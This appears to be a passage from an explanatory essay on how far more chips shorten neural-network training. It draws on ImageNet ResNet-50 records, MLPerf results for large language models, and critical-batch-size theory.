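Other groups combined these methods with their own. *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (Akiba, Suzuki and Fukuda, 2017), from Preferred Networks, started with an optimizer that adapts its step sizes and gradually switched to the usual one. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (Smith, Kindermans and colleagues, 2017) trained the first 30 epochs with 8,192 images per batch on half of a TPU pod, then doubled the batch and moved to the whole pod. This reached 76.1% accuracy in under 30 minutes. Using the doubled batch from the start took 22 minutes but reached only 75.0%, which fits the Facebook finding that large batches cause most of their problems early in training.

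Two Japanese companies then set records on the same public supercomputer, Sony in *Massively Distributed SGD* (Mikami, Suganuma and colleagues, 2018) and Fujitsu in *Yet Another Accelerated SGD* (Yamazaki, Kasagi and colleagues, 2019). Most later records come from MLPerf, an industry competition that measures the time to reach a set accuracy. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's entry with 1,024 TPUs, and *Exploring the limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes its entry with 4,096. In 2023 NVIDIA reported a training time of 11 seconds.

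| Year | Source | Chips | Batch size | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Goyal and colleagues, baseline | 8 P100 | 256 | 29 h | 76.4% |
| 2017 | Goyal and colleagues | 256 P100 | 8,192 | 1 h | 76.3% |
| 2017 | Smith and colleagues | Up to one TPU v2 pod | 8,192, then 16,384 | Under 30 min | 76.1% |
| 2017 | You and colleagues | 2,048 Knights Landing | 32,768 | 20 min | 75.4% |
| 2017 | Akiba and colleagues | 1,024 P100 | 32,768 | 15 min | 74.9% |
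| 2018 | Ying and colleagues | 1,024 TPU v3 | 32,768 | 2.2 min | 76.3% |
| 2018 | Mikami and colleagues | 3,456 V100 | 55,296 | 122 s | 75.3% |
| 2019 | Yamazaki and colleagues | 2,048 V100 | 81,920 | 74.7 s | 75.1% |
| 2019 | Kumar and colleagues (2019) | 1,024 TPU v3 | 32,768 | 76.9 s | MLPerf target |
| 2020 | Kumar and colleagues (2020) | 4,096 TPU v3 | – | Under 30 s | MLPerf target |
| 2023 | NVIDIA | Up to 3,584 H100 | – | 11 s | MLPerf target |

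MLPerf's accuracy target was 74.9% in its first round and has been higher since the second. A year after the 11-second result, NVIDIA took about the same time, 0.2 minutes on 3,584 GPUs, according to Wccftech. The largest MLPerf entries are now for language models, as in NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* (2026).

Yang You and colleagues predicted in 2017 that the fastest supercomputer of the day could train ResNet-50 in five seconds if a program could use all of it. They seem to have counted only the forward pass, at 7.7 billion operations per image. Ying and colleagues' count works out at about 25 billion per image, roughly what the forward and backward passes need together. On that count, the ideal time would have been 14 seconds.

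Batches could not keep growing along with the machines. Fujitsu's batch of 81,920 images left only 16 steps per epoch and 1,440 in total, and with anything larger the network fell short of 74.9% accuracy. A later optimizer reached 75.86% with batches of about 64,000 images but 74.82% with 96,000, according to *Accelerating Large Batch Training via Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio (GSNR)* (2023). *The Limit of the Batch Size* (2020) reports that results with "huge" batches of up to 1.28 million images, essentially the whole training set, contradict earlier work on large batches. You, Gitman and Ginsburg suggest that the limit exists because the average gradient over a very large batch is already close to the true gradient for the whole training set, so more images add little information.

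### How much came from more chips

Training time fell from 29 hours to 11 seconds, a speedup of about 9,500, while the number of chips grew at most 448-fold, from 8 to 3,584. Even if the work had divided perfectly among the chips, faster chips and better software and recipes must have contributed a factor of at least 21. Only the speedup from adding chips directly supports the argument against training hours. Some records allow a closer estimate.

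Akiba and colleagues used 128 times as many P100s as the Facebook baseline and trained their network about 116 times faster. They measured a scaling efficiency of 80% relative to one eight-GPU server, so the additional chips account for a factor of about 102, and better software probably accounts for the remaining factor of 1.14. Their network was 1.5 percentage points less accurate than Facebook's.

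Ying and colleagues cut training time from 7.2 hours on four second-generation TPUs to 2.2 minutes on 1,024 third-generation ones, a speedup of 196, while keeping accuracy at 76.3%. Their intermediate results help separate the effect of more chips from that of faster chips. Going from 4 to 256 of the older chips made the run 54 times faster. Switching from 256 older chips to 512 newer ones made it another 2.4 times faster, and doubling the newer chips to 1,024 made it another 1.5 times faster. If the doubling from 256 to 512 chips also gave a factor of 1.5, using more chips made the run about 120 times faster overall, and using faster chips about 1.6 times. The newer chips had 2.3 times the peak speed of the older ones, so the run used only part of their advantage.

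Yamazaki and colleagues at Fujitsu set their record of 74.7 seconds with 41% fewer GPUs than Mikami and colleagues, who had taken 122 seconds with the same type of GPU in the same building. Yamazaki's team used a larger batch, which reduced the number of steps from about 2,080 to 1,440, and their average step was also shorter. They also worked on tasks that take little time in a normal run but matter in one this short. Even so, the program spent about 6 of the 74.7 seconds setting up the network before training began.

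Google's 2019 entry is a similar example on a smaller scale. With the same 1,024 TPUs and the same batch size, Kumar and colleagues (2019) cut the time from 76.9 to 67.1 seconds by adjusting the optimizer so that the network needed 64 epochs instead of 72.8. MLPerf's main category did not allow this adjustment, so the official time is 76.9 seconds. The following year, storing the images uncompressed raised the throughput of the 4,096-chip system by 35%, because some of its CPUs had been too slow at decompressing large images.

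### Strict comparisons among the records

A few of these groups also ran the same recipe on two system sizes. *Scale out for large minibatch SGD* (2017) reports one such comparison, for ResNet-50 trained on supercomputers with Intel processors.

| Source | Chips or nodes | Batch size | Time | Accuracy | Scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scale out for large minibatch SGD* | 256 → 512 | 8,192 | 70 → 49 min | 74.1% for both | 71% |
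| You and colleagues | 512 → 2,048 | 32,768 | 60 → 20 min | 75.4% for both | 75% |
| Ying and colleagues | 512 → 1,024 | 32,768 | 3.3 → 2.2 min | 76.4% → 76.3% | 75% |

The first pair also had the same number of steps, 7,800. In the TPU pair, the larger system pooled its batch-normalization statistics and the smaller one did not, so the arithmetic differed slightly. All three comparisons support the second premise, since the accuracy stayed the same and the time fell. But they cover at most a fourfold increase in chips, which is too narrow a range to show that the possible reduction is large.

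With gradient accumulation, a single eight-GPU Facebook server could have run the one-hour recipe by processing each batch of 8,192 images in 32 rounds. At the measured efficiency, that would have taken about 29 hours. The method would have been the same, including the batch size, learning rates and 14,000 steps. By the same reasoning, the 15-minute recipe would take about 25 hours on one of Akiba and colleagues' eight-GPU servers. Both times are estimates based on measured speeds and on Goyal and colleagues' check that accumulation gives equivalent results.

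### Whether changing the recipe weakens the argument

The 29-hour run with small batches and the one-hour run with large batches used different methods, so they are the same run only in a loose sense. This weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because gradient accumulation lets the large-batch recipe run on fewer devices. The same recipe can take an hour or more than a day depending only on the hardware, so neither time is a property of what the network learned.

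A loose comparison has to account for computation as well as time. If developers may change anything, a shorter time might only mean that they found a more efficient way to train, as with KataGo. Linear scaling, warmup and LARS let developers spread the work over more chips without reducing the number of images that ResNet-50 had to process. The tuning that saved Google nearly nine epochs did reduce the work, so, like KataGo's improvements, it should not count as evidence about hardware parallelism.

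A larger batch sometimes increases the total computation. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the first MLPerf round, ResNet-50 needed about 64 epochs to reach the target with batches of about 4,000 images and could need more than 80 with batches of 16,000, a 30% increase in computation. If four times as many chips shared the larger batch perfectly, the run would take a third as long. Compute is therefore not quite constant in loose comparisons, but it changes far less than training time does. Some of the 30% reflected immature training recipes. By the next round, the tuned version of Google's entry needed only 64 epochs at a batch size of 32,768, even though the target was higher.

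The records are weaker evidence where accuracy fell. Akiba and colleagues reached 74.9%, which they called comparable to earlier results. That is 1.4 percentage points below Facebook's one-hour run, or about 700 more mistakes on the test photographs. Repeated runs at Facebook differed by only about 0.1 points. The fairest of these loose comparisons are between runs that reached 76.3%, where training time still fell from 29 hours to 2.2 minutes.

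Two networks with the same accuracy could still differ in other abilities, so Goyal and colleagues used their trained networks as the starting point for a different task, finding and outlining objects in pictures. Networks trained with batches of 256 to 8,192 images scored between 35.8 and 35.9 on the standard measure for locating objects. Those trained with batches of 16,384, which had already done worse on ImageNet, scored 35.1. At least on this task, batch size made no difference as long as ImageNet accuracy did not drop.

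The need for new recipes did limit what hardware could do at the time. A laboratory with 1,024 GPUs at the start of 2017 could not have trained ResNet-50 in 15 minutes, because researchers had not yet worked out how to keep the network accurate with such large batches. Mattson and colleagues note that even changing the number of chips requires new training settings, and finding good ones can take many trial runs. When a developer trains a new kind of system for the first time, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, more chips can shorten the run only as far as the developer knows how to use them.

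## What MLPerf training times show

The strict ImageNet comparisons covered at most a fourfold increase in chips, for a network with only 25 million parameters. MLPerf, the competition behind the later ResNet-50 records, now includes language models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and companies have trained them on as many as 10,240 GPUs. Its results are a better guide to how much extra chips shorten training at that scale. They also include some very short times for very large models that are easy to misread, such as 7.07 minutes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

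### How the benchmark works

The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf Training. Each benchmark specifies a model, a dataset and a quality target, and companies submit the wall-clock time their systems need to train the model to that target. A system that processes data quickly can still score badly if its batches are so large that the model needs more data to reach the target.

For language models that learn to predict text, the target is a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. At a loss of 3.6, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e³·⁶ ≈ 37 equally likely tokens. The 37 is the model's perplexity, so MLCommons also calls the loss "log perplexity".

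Chance affects how soon a run reaches its target, so companies repeat each benchmark. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, the score is the average of the runs left after dropping the fastest and the slowest. Llama 3.1 405B is so expensive to train that MLCommons requires only three runs and reports the median. The scores still vary by very roughly 5% for benchmarks that don't involve images.

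Results belong to one of two divisions. The closed division is for comparing hardware and software, so everyone must use the same model as MLCommons' reference program. The open division also allows other models and training methods. For Llama 3.1 405B, the closed division also fixes most of the training settings. Companies can choose the batch size, but a formula then determines the learning rate.

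MLCommons also corrects for runs that reach the target with unusually little data. It uses reference convergence points, which record how much data the reference program needed at particular batch sizes. If a run with the same settings needs fewer epochs than the reference, MLCommons scales its time up to match the expected number of epochs, so the published time can be longer than the measured time.

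MLPerf results are loose comparisons, in the sense used above for ImageNet, because the batch size can differ between systems. They are still more uniform than the early ImageNet records because no one can trade accuracy for speed.

The June 2026 round, v6.0, has the most useful results for judging how the number of chips affects training time. Round v6.1 followed on November 16, 2026. It kept the benchmark for DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but dropped the one for Llama 3.1 405B.

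### Near-linear scaling

In v6.0, the cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 on three system sizes. All three used NVIDIA GB300 chips and the same 8-bit number format. The efficiencies in the table are relative to the smallest system.

| GPUs | Time | Speedup | Scaling efficiency | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 min | 1 | 100% | 189 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 min | 1.79 | 90% | 211 |
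| 8,192 | 2.02 min | 2.74 | 69% | 276 |

CoreWeave describes this as "near-linear scaling efficiency" in its statement for MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*. The description fits the first doubling but not the second, which made training only 1.53 times faster. With linear scaling, the largest system would have finished in 1.39 minutes. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Even if the smallest system's time was 5% too short and the largest system's 5% too long, the true efficiency would be only about 76%.

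CoreWeave's returns diminished as it added GPUs. The first 2,048 additional GPUs saved 2.45 minutes, and the next 4,096 saved 1.07 minutes. Yet CoreWeave also writes that its customers can speed up training "without seeing diminishing returns" from communication bottlenecks.

Communication may not be the only reason. If CoreWeave used larger batches on the larger systems, the model may have needed more data. Small fixed delays also matter more in such short runs. A 10-second delay would take up 3% of the time on 2,048 GPUs and 8% on 8,192.

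Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of training time on still more GPUs. If 0.85 minutes of the smallest system's time stayed fixed as GPUs were added, the law would give 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, as CoreWeave measured, and 3.19 on 4,096, close to the actual 3.09. On the same assumption, 16,384 GPUs would take about 1.4 minutes, and no number of GPUs could take less than 0.85. This curve is fitted to only three results, so it does not establish how much of the benchmark's time is really serial.

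Other DeepSeek-V3 results also show efficiency falling as systems grow. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that using four times as many NVIDIA Vera Rubin GPUs cut training from 16 minutes to about four in v6.1. Wccftech lists v6.0 times for 4,096 and 8,192 of the older GB200 GPUs.

| GPU type | GPUs | Time | Scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
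| Vera Rubin | 256 → 1,024 | 16 → 4.14 min | 97% |
| GB300 | 2,048 → 4,096 | 5.54 → 3.09 min | 90% |
| GB300 | 4,096 → 8,192 | 3.09 → 2.02 min | 76% |
| GB200 | 4,096 → 8,192 | 4.38 → 3.34 min | 66% |

The Vera Rubin pair is close to the ideal case in the argument against training hours. The time DeepSeek-V3 took to reach the target fell by almost three-quarters, while GPU-hours rose only from about 68 to 71. The only apparent reason for the shorter time is the larger system.

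Llama 3.1 405B has the widest range of GPU counts. Genkina reports in *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* that submissions to the 2025 round (v5.0) used from 512 to 8,192 GPUs and reached about 90% of ideal scaling. Sixteen times as many GPUs therefore made training about 14 times faster. This goes well beyond the fourfold increases in the strict ImageNet comparisons and supports the premise that training time can be greatly reduced.

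Smaller models benefit less from large systems. GPT-OSS 20B has about a thirtieth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3. According to MLCommons, the cloud company Lambda trained GPT-OSS 20B to the target in 96.46 minutes on eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, and CoreWeave took 26.98 minutes on 64. CoreWeave used eight times as many GPUs but was only 3.6 times as fast, though the two companies may have used different software. NVIDIA lists the fastest v6.0 result for this model as 7.43 minutes, on 512 GB300s, which are faster than B200s. That run was 13 times as fast as Lambda's, with 64 times as many GPUs.

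Llama 3.1 8B shows a similar pattern. CoreWeave needed 16.54 minutes on 64 B200s, and the fastest system needed 4.46 minutes on 1,024 GB200s. Sixteen times as many GPUs of the same generation made training 3.7 times faster. How far hardware can shorten training therefore depends on the model. At 1,024 GPUs, DeepSeek-V3 was still getting almost the full benefit of each additional chip, while Llama 3.1 8B was getting far less.

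Even when efficiency drops, GPU-hours usually change less than training time. Between CoreWeave's smallest and largest DeepSeek-V3 systems, training time fell by a factor of 2.74 and GPU-hours rose by a factor of 1.46. Training compute probably rose by less than that, since the GPUs must have spent some of the additional hours waiting. GPU-hours rose more for GPT-OSS 20B, from about 13 on 8 B200s to 29 on 64, while training time fell by a factor of 3.6.

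### Different times on the same number of chips

Training time also varies when the number of chips stays the same. On 1,024 GPUs, training DeepSeek-V3 took 8.03 minutes with GB300s and 4.14 minutes with Vera Rubin GPUs, according to NVIDIA (2026). In the other six v6.1 benchmarks, the Vera Rubin GPUs were 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as the GB300s. A system with 4,096 GB200s trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.38 minutes, nearly the same time as the 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs.

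Software improvements can also speed up training. NVIDIA reports that over about three months its engineers raised the speed of a GB300 training DeepSeek-V3 by 27%, from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second, without new hardware.

The power supplied to each GPU can also affect training time. The benchmarking company Krai ran a fine-tuning benchmark on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer with NVIDIA's GH200 chips, and on servers with H200 GPUs. Krai reports in its MLCommons statement that training took 30% to 35% longer on the GH200s than on the same number of H200s. The GH200s drew about 510 watts each and the H200s about 700, which Krai considers the main reason for the difference.

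These differences strengthen the case against treating training hours as a property of the capability gain.

### What "Llama 3.1 405B in 7.07 minutes" means

The fastest v6.0 result for Llama 3.1 405B came from Microsoft Azure, which reached the target in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GB200s. Azure's run started from the model Meta had already trained, so this time doesn't include the months Meta took to train it.

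MLCommons originally planned to start the Llama 3.1 405B benchmark from its own checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. It had done this for its earlier GPT-3 benchmark, where it trained a model from random parameters and companies continued the training until the model reached the target. For Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons trained a new checkpoint on 32 billion tokens. But the model was still at an early, unstable stage, and runs that started from it varied too much to compare systems fairly.

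MLCommons then tried the finished model, which gave much more consistent results but had nothing new to learn from C4, the benchmark's dataset of English web pages. So MLCommons gave it something to learn by changing its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Meta's tokenizer had a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, while the replacement, from the Mixtral 8x22B model, has 32,000.

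A language model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The benchmark loads only the first 32,000 of Meta's 128,256 rows, and with the new tokenizer most of these rows stand for different tokens than before. The rest of the model keeps its weights from Meta's run, but training has to adapt them to text that is split into tokens differently.

The run ends long before the model has fully adapted. Its target is a log perplexity of 5.6, or a perplexity of about 270. The target for GPT-3, a model less than half the size, was a log perplexity of 2.69 on the same dataset, or a perplexity of about 15. The two benchmarks divide text into tokens differently, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the difference in tokens is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

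Azure's 7.07 minutes is therefore the time it took to partly adapt a finished model to a new tokenizer. This task is a reasonable test of hardware because each step involves the same kinds of calculation and communication as ordinary training. But the result doesn't directly measure how long it would take to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch on the same GPUs.

The GPT-3 benchmark also covered only a small part of a full run. MLCommons writes that it trained the GPT-3 checkpoint for the benchmark on about 12.6 trillion tokens, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 12.6 billion, since OpenAI trained the original GPT-3 on only about 300 billion. Training GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 12.6 trillion tokens would also take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the usual six operations per parameter per token, twice the compute of the Llama 3 70B run.

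### Where the other benchmarks start

The DeepSeek-V3 benchmark also starts from a checkpoint. MLCommons (2026) gives its target as a loss of 3.6 and mentions that the model may send too many tokens to some experts in the first steps "after checkpoint loading". The times of 5.54, 3.09 and 2.02 minutes therefore cover only the additional training after the checkpoint.

The amount of additional training is small. NVIDIA's best reported speed for DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s is 6,338 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, 8,192 GPUs would process about 6.3 billion tokens in 2.02 minutes. DeepSeek trained the original model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so if CoreWeave's GPUs ran no faster than NVIDIA's reported speed, its fastest run covered less than a two-thousandth of the original training.

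Two of the smaller language models do start from random parameters. One is Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026), and the other is GPT-OSS 20B. A run that starts from scratch can still be incomplete, because its target can be a level that the model reaches early. MLCommons (2026) describes the GPT-OSS 20B benchmark as a "representative sliver" of complete training.

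### Months into minutes

NVIDIA concludes from the v6.0 results that companies can "compress standard multi-month training cycles into a matter of minutes or hours". The benchmark times do not support the claim about minutes, because none of these runs did months' worth of training.

The claim about hours is less far-fetched. At NVIDIA's best reported speed, 8,192 GB300s would process DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens in about 79 hours, or a little over three days. If efficiency fell as much in scaling to that many GPUs as it did in CoreWeave's series, the run would take nearly five days. Both estimates assume that the system runs without interruption and that the model learns as much from each token as it did in DeepSeek's run.

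A few days would still be a large reduction and would support the argument against training hours. But the estimate is extrapolated from speed rather than measured in MLPerf. NVIDIA writes in a companion post that production runs can last weeks or months on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Developers with more chips do not necessarily finish sooner, because they may use them to train larger models or train on more data.

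### A batch too large for the cluster

Settings meant for a large system can slow training on a small one, as a series of runs by the computer company HPE shows. HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B to the benchmark's target on a single rack of GB300s. Its first run took 475 minutes. Shortening the learning-rate warmup to 150 steps cut the time to 158 minutes, and using smaller batches as well cut it to 50 minutes. HPE submitted two of its results in the open division.

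The shorter warmup made training 3.0 times faster. The learning rate is still rising during warmup, so the model learns little from each batch. Warmup is a small part of a full training run, but a benchmark run is so short that a long warmup can take up much of it, especially when each step uses a large batch.

The smaller batches came with a further 3.2-fold speedup. A rack has to process a large batch in many pieces before it can update the parameters once. If the last pieces barely improve the gradient, the rack would train the model faster by updating sooner and starting on a new batch. If the rack processed data at the same speed in both runs, the model needed less than a third as much data with the smaller batches.

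Part of that saving may still come from the warmup. A 150-step warmup uses less data when each batch is smaller, and HPE may have changed the number of warmup steps again in its fastest run.

The effect is much larger than the one Mattson and colleagues found for ResNet-50, where a fourfold increase in batch size raised the data needed to reach the same target by about 30%. The two effects are hard to compare directly because HPE's statement doesn't include its batch sizes.

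HPE's statement doesn't give the number of GPUs either. A full rack contains 72, but another company, Quanta Cloud Technology, used only 64 of them in its v6.0 runs. The table therefore gives a range for HPE's GPU-hours.

| Company | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 8,192 GB200 | 7.07 min | 965 |
| CoreWeave | 4,096 GB300 | 9.77 min | 667 |
| HPE, first run | 64–72 GB300 | 475 min | 507–570 |
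| HPE, shorter warmup | 64–72 GB300 | 158 min | 169–190 |
| HPE, shorter warmup and smaller batches | 64–72 GB300 | 50 min | 53–60 |

Azure used 114 to 128 times as many GPUs as HPE. It trained 67 times faster than HPE's first run but only 7 times faster than HPE's fastest. Azure used 16 to 18 times as many GPU-hours as that fastest run, a larger factor than the 7-fold reduction in training time. This is the opposite of what happened with DeepSeek-V3, and it is evidence against the idea that the work needed for a capability gain is nearly constant while wall-clock hours vary.

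But the comparison exaggerates the problem. GB300s are up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200s, according to NVIDIA, and HPE could shorten the warmup in ways that the closed division may not have allowed Azure to copy. If a shorter warmup had helped Azure as much as it helped HPE, Azure would have finished in about 2.4 minutes and used around 320 GPU-hours. That would have made it 21 times as fast as HPE's best run, with 5 to 6 times the GPU-hours. Time would again vary more than GPU-hours, but the large system would still do several times as much work to reach the same target.

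HPE's runs also complicate estimates of how long a large run would take on a few chips. These estimates usually assume that the smaller system would use the same training recipe. That assumption is right for testing whether hours are intrinsic to a given method, but a developer with few chips could choose a better recipe. Facebook's two ResNet-50 recipes both take about 29 hours on eight GPUs, so the choice between them makes no difference, but changing the recipe on HPE's rack cut the time almost tenfold.

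## Critical batch size and the number of steps that must be taken in turn

HPE's rack probably gained from smaller batches because the last examples in each large batch hardly improved the gradient. The same effect limits developers who have many chips. Enlarging the batch lets them use more chips and take fewer optimizer steps, but only up to a point. The remaining steps must be taken in sequence, however many chips are available. Their number depends on the model, the data and the optimizer, and researchers have measured it for many combinations.

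### Why larger batches help less and less

Ideally an optimizer would use the true gradient, averaged over all the data the model could train on. Computing it at every step would take far too long, so the optimizer estimates it from a batch of examples. The typical error of this estimate shrinks with the square root of the batch size. A batch of 100 examples has a tenth of the error of a single example, and a batch of 10,000 has a hundredth. The first tenfold reduction in error takes 99 more examples, and the second takes another 9,900.

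*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) describes what happens at the two extremes of batch size. With a very small batch, the estimated gradient is mostly noise. The errors largely cancel out over successive updates, so combining several batches into one would make almost the same progress in a single step. With a very large batch, the estimate is nearly exact, so two random batches give almost the same gradient, and doubling the batch size doubles the computation for little benefit.

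The change from one extreme to the other comes where noise and signal are about equal. McCandlish and colleagues locate it with a ratio called the gradient noise scale. A gradient has one component for each parameter, and each component varies from example to example. In its simplest form,

noise scale = (sum of the components' variances) / (squared length of the true gradient)

If the batch size equals the noise scale, the typical error in the gradient estimate is as large as the true gradient. A batch 100 times as large reduces the error to a tenth of that size.

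Measuring this ratio takes almost no extra computation in data-parallel training, because every chip already computes a gradient for its own share of the batch. Noise makes these gradients longer, on average, than the combined gradient, and the difference in length shows how much noise there is.

### The trade-off between steps and examples

The noise scale also determines how much a single step can achieve. Suppose the loss curves equally in every direction, with curvature h. Let g² be the squared length of the true gradient, v the summed variance for one example, B the batch size and r the learning rate. The expected fall in the loss after one step is then

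r × g² − ½ × r² × h × (g² + v/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the cost of overshooting. Noise raises that cost because part of every step goes in a useless direction. Choosing the learning rate that makes the total as large as possible gives

progress per step = greatest possible progress / (1 + noise scale / B)

A batch a tenth the size of the noise scale makes 9% of the progress that a perfect gradient would allow. A batch equal to the noise scale makes 50%, and one ten times as large makes 91%. The best learning rate follows the same curve, so the linear scaling rule works only for small batches.

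The step is now short from one update to a whole run. Suppose a run with perfect gradients would need Smin steps to reach some level of performance. With batches of B examples, the progress of each perfect step takes 1 + noise scale/B real steps. The number of steps S and the number of examples E are therefore

S = Smin × (1 + noise scale / B)

E = B × S = Smin × (noise scale + B)

With very small batches, E approaches its minimum, Emin, which is Smin multiplied by the noise scale. Dividing each quantity by its minimum and subtracting one leaves noise scale/B for the steps and B/noise scale for the examples. Multiplying the two gives the trade-off in McCandlish and colleagues' paper:

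(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

The noise scale changes during a run, but the relationship still holds for a fixed batch size if the noise scale is averaged over the run's progress. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as Emin/Smin, the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps. A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum of each.

Suppose Smin is 10,000 steps and Emin is 10 billion tokens, so the critical batch size is 1 million tokens. In the table, we assume that the number of chips grows with the batch and the step time stays constant.

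| Batch size (tokens) | Relative number of chips | Steps | Tokens processed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 110,000 | 11 billion | 1 |
| 1 million | 10 | 20,000 | 20 billion | 5.5 |
| 9 million | 90 | 11,111 | 100 billion | 9.9 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 10,100 | 1,010 billion | 10.9 |

Raising the batch size from 1 million to 9 million tokens takes nine times as many chips and uses five times the compute, but makes training only 1.8 times faster. No batch size can bring the run below 10,000 steps. S can also be written as Smin + Emin/B, which has the same form as Amdahl's law, with the minimum number of steps, Smin, as the serial part.

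This limits the claim that compute describes a capability gain better than hours do. When batch size grows with the number of chips, compute is steadier than hours only below the critical batch size. Between the first two rows, training time falls by a factor of 5.5 while compute rises by a factor of 1.8. Between the next two rows, time falls by a factor of 1.8 while compute rises by a factor of five.

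The speedup from a larger cluster depends on whether the recipe is held fixed. Suppose a cluster takes one second to process a batch of 1 million tokens and update the model. It finishes the 20,000-step run in 5.6 hours. A cluster nine times as large, using batches of 9 million tokens, finishes the 11,111-step run in 3.1 hours. The smaller cluster could also use the 9-million-token recipe by accumulating gradients, but each step would take nine seconds and the run 27.8 hours. Nine times the chips therefore give a speedup of 9 if both clusters use that recipe, but 1.8 if each uses the better recipe for its size.

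A developer deciding whether to buy more chips needs the lower figure. The difference also helps explain HPE's results. If smaller batches were the only reason its rack needed less than a third as much data, then by the formula the original batch would have been more than twice the critical size.

### Measured critical batch sizes

McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula by training models on each task at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each one. They recorded how many steps and examples the quickest run needed to reach a given level of performance, and fitted the trade-off curve to the results. The curve fitted most tasks well, though the critical batch size varied enormously between tasks.

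| Task | Critical batch size early in training | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 20 images | 200 images |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 300 images | 900 images |
| ImageNet | 1,000 images | 15,000 images |
| Text (Billion Word) | 700 tokens | 100,000 tokens |

"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" estimates a critical batch size of more than 8 million observations for a program that played the video game Dota 2 in teams of five. The paper suggests that harder tasks allow larger batches because their examples have less in common, so each one adds more information.

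The critical batch size also rises during a training run, usually by a factor of ten or more. As the model improves, the true gradient gets smaller while the differences between the examples' gradients stay about the same, so averaging over more examples becomes more useful.

A critical batch size depends partly on the training recipe, which limits how far measurements such as the ImageNet figure of 15,000 can be trusted. If that figure were right, Facebook's run with batches of 8,192 images should have needed about 50% more examples than the run with batches of 256, but it reached nearly the same accuracy with the same 90 passes through the data. The results from the first MLPerf round, in which four times the batch size required 30% more computation, imply a critical batch size of about 36,000 images. McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is lower than other groups' results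 would suggest, and mention that they did not use layer-wise learning rates.

The derivation also greatly simplifies training by considering only the best next step, treating the loss surface as a simple bowl and assuming a well-chosen learning rate. It describes performance on the training data and does not show whether the model does equally well on new examples.

In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues at Google (2018) counted the steps each model needed to reach a fixed error rate on new examples. At the time, researchers disagreed about whether large batches harmed the finished model. The team trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of network, dataset and optimizer, and tuned the settings separately for each batch size.

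Every combination showed the same pattern. At first, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps, which Shallue and colleagues call perfect scaling. Further increases gave diminishing returns until training reached "maximal data parallelism", where larger batches saved no more steps. These three regions correspond to batches far below, near and far above the critical size on McCandlish and colleagues' curve. *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training* (2020) reports the same regions for networks with many of their connections removed.

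Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that large batches necessarily make a model worse. They traced much of the disagreement on this question to how researchers had decided when to stop training. A fixed number of passes through the data favors small batches because they allow more steps, while a fixed number of steps favors large batches because the model trains on more data. Some runs did need adjustments, such as ResNet-50, which reached the target with batches above 16,384 images only when the researchers softened the training labels slightly to prevent overfitting.

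The batch size at which returns began to diminish depended strongly on the network. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 could use much larger batches than VGG-11, an older design. Transformers could use larger batches than LSTMs, which had previously dominated language processing. A developer can therefore increase the number of chips that usefully speed up training by choosing a different network.

### More data allows larger batches

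Developers usually train larger language models on more text, which makes it hard to tell whether model size or data caused a change in critical batch size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*. They trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps each needed to reach a target loss. They kept the learning rate constant after warmup and evaluated a running average of the model's parameters, which avoided having to fix the length of a run in advance, as learning-rate schedules normally require.

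They define the critical batch size more strictly than McCandlish and colleagues do, as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more steps than perfect scaling would. On the trade-off curve, that batch is only about a fifth as large as the one at which the number of training examples needed doubles, so critical batch sizes reported under the two definitions are not interchangeable.

When data grew in proportion to model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, the results fitted

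critical batch size = 93.2 × (millions of parameters)^0.47

with batch size counted in sequences of 512 tokens. This gives about 0.5 million tokens for a model with 151 million parameters and 1.3 million tokens for one with 1.2 billion. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained all the models on about 3 billion tokens, the exponent fell to 0.087. An eightfold increase in model size then raised the critical batch size by only about 20%. Training a single model for longer raised it about as much as scaling up model and data together, so nearly all of the growth came from the data.

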